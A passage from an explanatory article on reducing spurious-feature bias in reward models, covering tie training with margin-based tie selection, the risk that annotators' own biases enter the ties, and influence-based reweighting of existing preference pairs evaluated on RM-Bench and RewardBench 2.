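A tie can increase reliance on spurious features if the direction is wrong. When several spurious features are correlated, for example, reducing the weight on one may increase the weight on another. In their log-linear experiment, the researchers added each tie on its own, retrained the model and compared the result with the estimate. The estimates had the right sign 99.8% of the time, including for every tie predicted to increase reliance.

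Calculating the direction is expensive for a language model, and it requires a way to measure spurious reliance. The margin needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained and reference models. Moya and colleagues prove that if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as those in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

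$$m\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

The benefit of training on a tie always increases with the size of the margin. A tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The best simple rule under these assumptions is to choose the ties on which the model has the strongest preference, in either direction.

They tested the rule on two tasks with the same small Llama model. The hotel task was similar to the earlier one, except that the correlation was weaker and the model had to give the full profile of its chosen hotel. To make a tie, they took the better hotel and replaced its seven spurious attributes with those of a random hotel. For the emoji task, they took PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs annotated for safety, and kept only pairs with exactly one safe response, which was always the preferred one. They inserted up to eight small blue diamonds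 into each response, nearly always putting more in the safe one. Each tie paired the safe response with the same response without its diamonds.

| 500 ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs | Hotels, correlation reversed | Emojis, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties with large margins worked better than 750 random ones, and on emojis 500 did. The more demanding estimate worked about as well as the margin rule on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis, so developers seem to lose little by using margins alone.

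Moya and colleagues point out that accuracy under reversal can also rise because a model has learned to penalise diamonds. They therefore included a test in which the spurious features are unrelated to quality, so a preference in either direction can only cause mistakes. In the log-linear experiment, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with the 100 largest-margin ties, which suggests that the ties mostly reduced the bias rather than reversed it. On data like the training set, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.2%, when they used all 500 ties, because the spurious features did help to predict the labels there.

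The margin rule could be riskier with natural data. These experiments construct every tie so that the two responses are equally good. When annotators judge two real responses to be equal but the model strongly prefers one, the model may be biased, or it may have detected an error that the annotators missed. Choosing the pairs with the largest margins would include both cases, and training on the second would make the model less sensitive to errors. Rewrites carry the same risk, since a rewriter that accidentally removes a useful fact could produce a large margin.

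### Who can say that two responses are equal

The most serious objection to tie training is that it relies on someone to recognize ties. If annotators put length bias into the ordinary labels because longer answers impressed them, they will also judge a long answer and a slightly better short one to be equally good, so their ties will contain the bias that tie training is meant to remove.

We can calculate the effect in the log-linear model. Suppose that a judge treats one unit of length as worth $b$ units of quality. In a pair that this judge calls equal, a response that is longer by $\Delta\ell$ is worse by $b\,\Delta\ell$. The margin on the pair is

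$$m = \beta\,(w_s - b\,w_q)\,\Delta\ell$$

and the tie loss is lowest at $w_s = b\,w_q$. Training on enough of these ties gives the model the judge's own rate of exchange between length and quality. The next table applies this to the example in which the annotators of the ordinary pairs valued quality and length equally, again with 25% ties.

| Who identifies the ties | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
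|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same annotators ($b = 1$) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A more careful judge ($b = 0.2$) | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| A perfect judge ($b = 0$) | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The objection is right about the second row. A model that has learned its annotators' preferences already gives equal scores to responses they call equal, so the margins are zero and training on those pairs changes nothing. But the ties could be judged by different people, or more slowly. A developer might label most pairs quickly and cheaply, then pay experts to check facts and follow arguments in a much smaller number of possible ties. This would remove the part of the bias that comes from haste. It can't remove a bias that the experts share, so no number of ties would bring the weight below the experts' own level.

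Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hard to verify, but argue that tied responses don't need to be exactly equal, as long as their difference in quality is small compared with their difference in spurious features. They simulated ties in which the quality features had a variance of 0.1 and the spurious features a variance of 5, and the spurious weights still fell sharply. This answers the concern about random mistakes, which go in both directions and mainly act as a mild penalty on the quality weights. The simulation did not include a judge who is consistently lenient towards long answers.

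When a coin flip decides which of two nearly equal responses is labelled as better, a biased expert can affect which pairs enter the training set but not which response wins. If the experts instead had to pick the slightly better response, the judgement would be harder, and length or tone could easily influence it.

Developers can avoid some of these judgements by making ties themselves. If they know the attribute, they can change it directly, as with the blue diamonds, where anyone can see that removing a diamond leaves the safety advice unchanged. For tone or verbosity, a language model would have to rewrite the response without changing its quality, which often failed in the one-attribute tests. Rewriting twice, as RATE does, could produce better ties because both versions would contain the rewriter's usual corrections. When nobody knows which attributes matter, Moya and colleagues suggest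 combining responses across prompts, as RRM does. This requires no judgement of quality but provides little information about attributes that depend on the prompt.

Ties collected from annotators may have an advantage over all of these, because two natural responses of equal quality usually differ in many ways, including ways nobody has thought to name. Training on them should weaken any preference for those differences. Such ties may be easy to find, since some dataset builders discard them, as those of the legal dataset did, and others, such as NVIDIA, don't give annotators the option of marking a tie.

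The experiments do not test this advantage. The ties varied the same attributes that the tests later manipulated, and apart from the safety responses with added diamonds, the data were synthetic. Using ties from ordinary annotation to reduce length bias or sycophancy in a large model would be a much harder test, because nobody could guarantee that the tied responses were equally good.

### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

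In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues improved accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response, by changing how much each existing pair counts in training. This method does not require anyone to identify ties or write new responses.

To choose the weights, they estimate what would happen to a benchmark result if a particular training pair counted for more. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model's parameters and record each version's loss on the benchmark and on every training pair. If the versions that fit a certain pair well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. In symbols, the estimated effect of pair $j$ is

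$$\chi_j = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on the benchmark category, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair, $L$ the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers then specify the changes they want, a lower loss on Hard and a higher one on Easy, and solve for a set of weights that would produce them if all effects were small and simply added up.

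With the first set of weights, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the drop to a small class of training pairs, and they confirmed the cause with an ablation. They then set separate targets for each subject area and difficulty level. The resulting weights raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the first set, but overall RM-Bench accuracy rose by 1.7 points instead of falling by 0.4. But on RewardBench 2, which they had not used to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first set. Fitting the weights to finer details of one benchmark may have made them less suitable for another.

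The weights seem to reflect properties of the data as well as of the model. Weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also reduced bias in the 2B and 27B versions and, to some extent, in Llama 3.1 8B.

Patterning still depends on a judgement of quality, which RM-Bench supplied by labelling responses as correct or incorrect. It also needs training pairs that separate the attributes. In the egg example, the correction and the greeting always appear together, so every weighting of the pairs would reward both. Adding a single tie between two correct answers, one with a greeting and one without, would begin to separate the two attributes.
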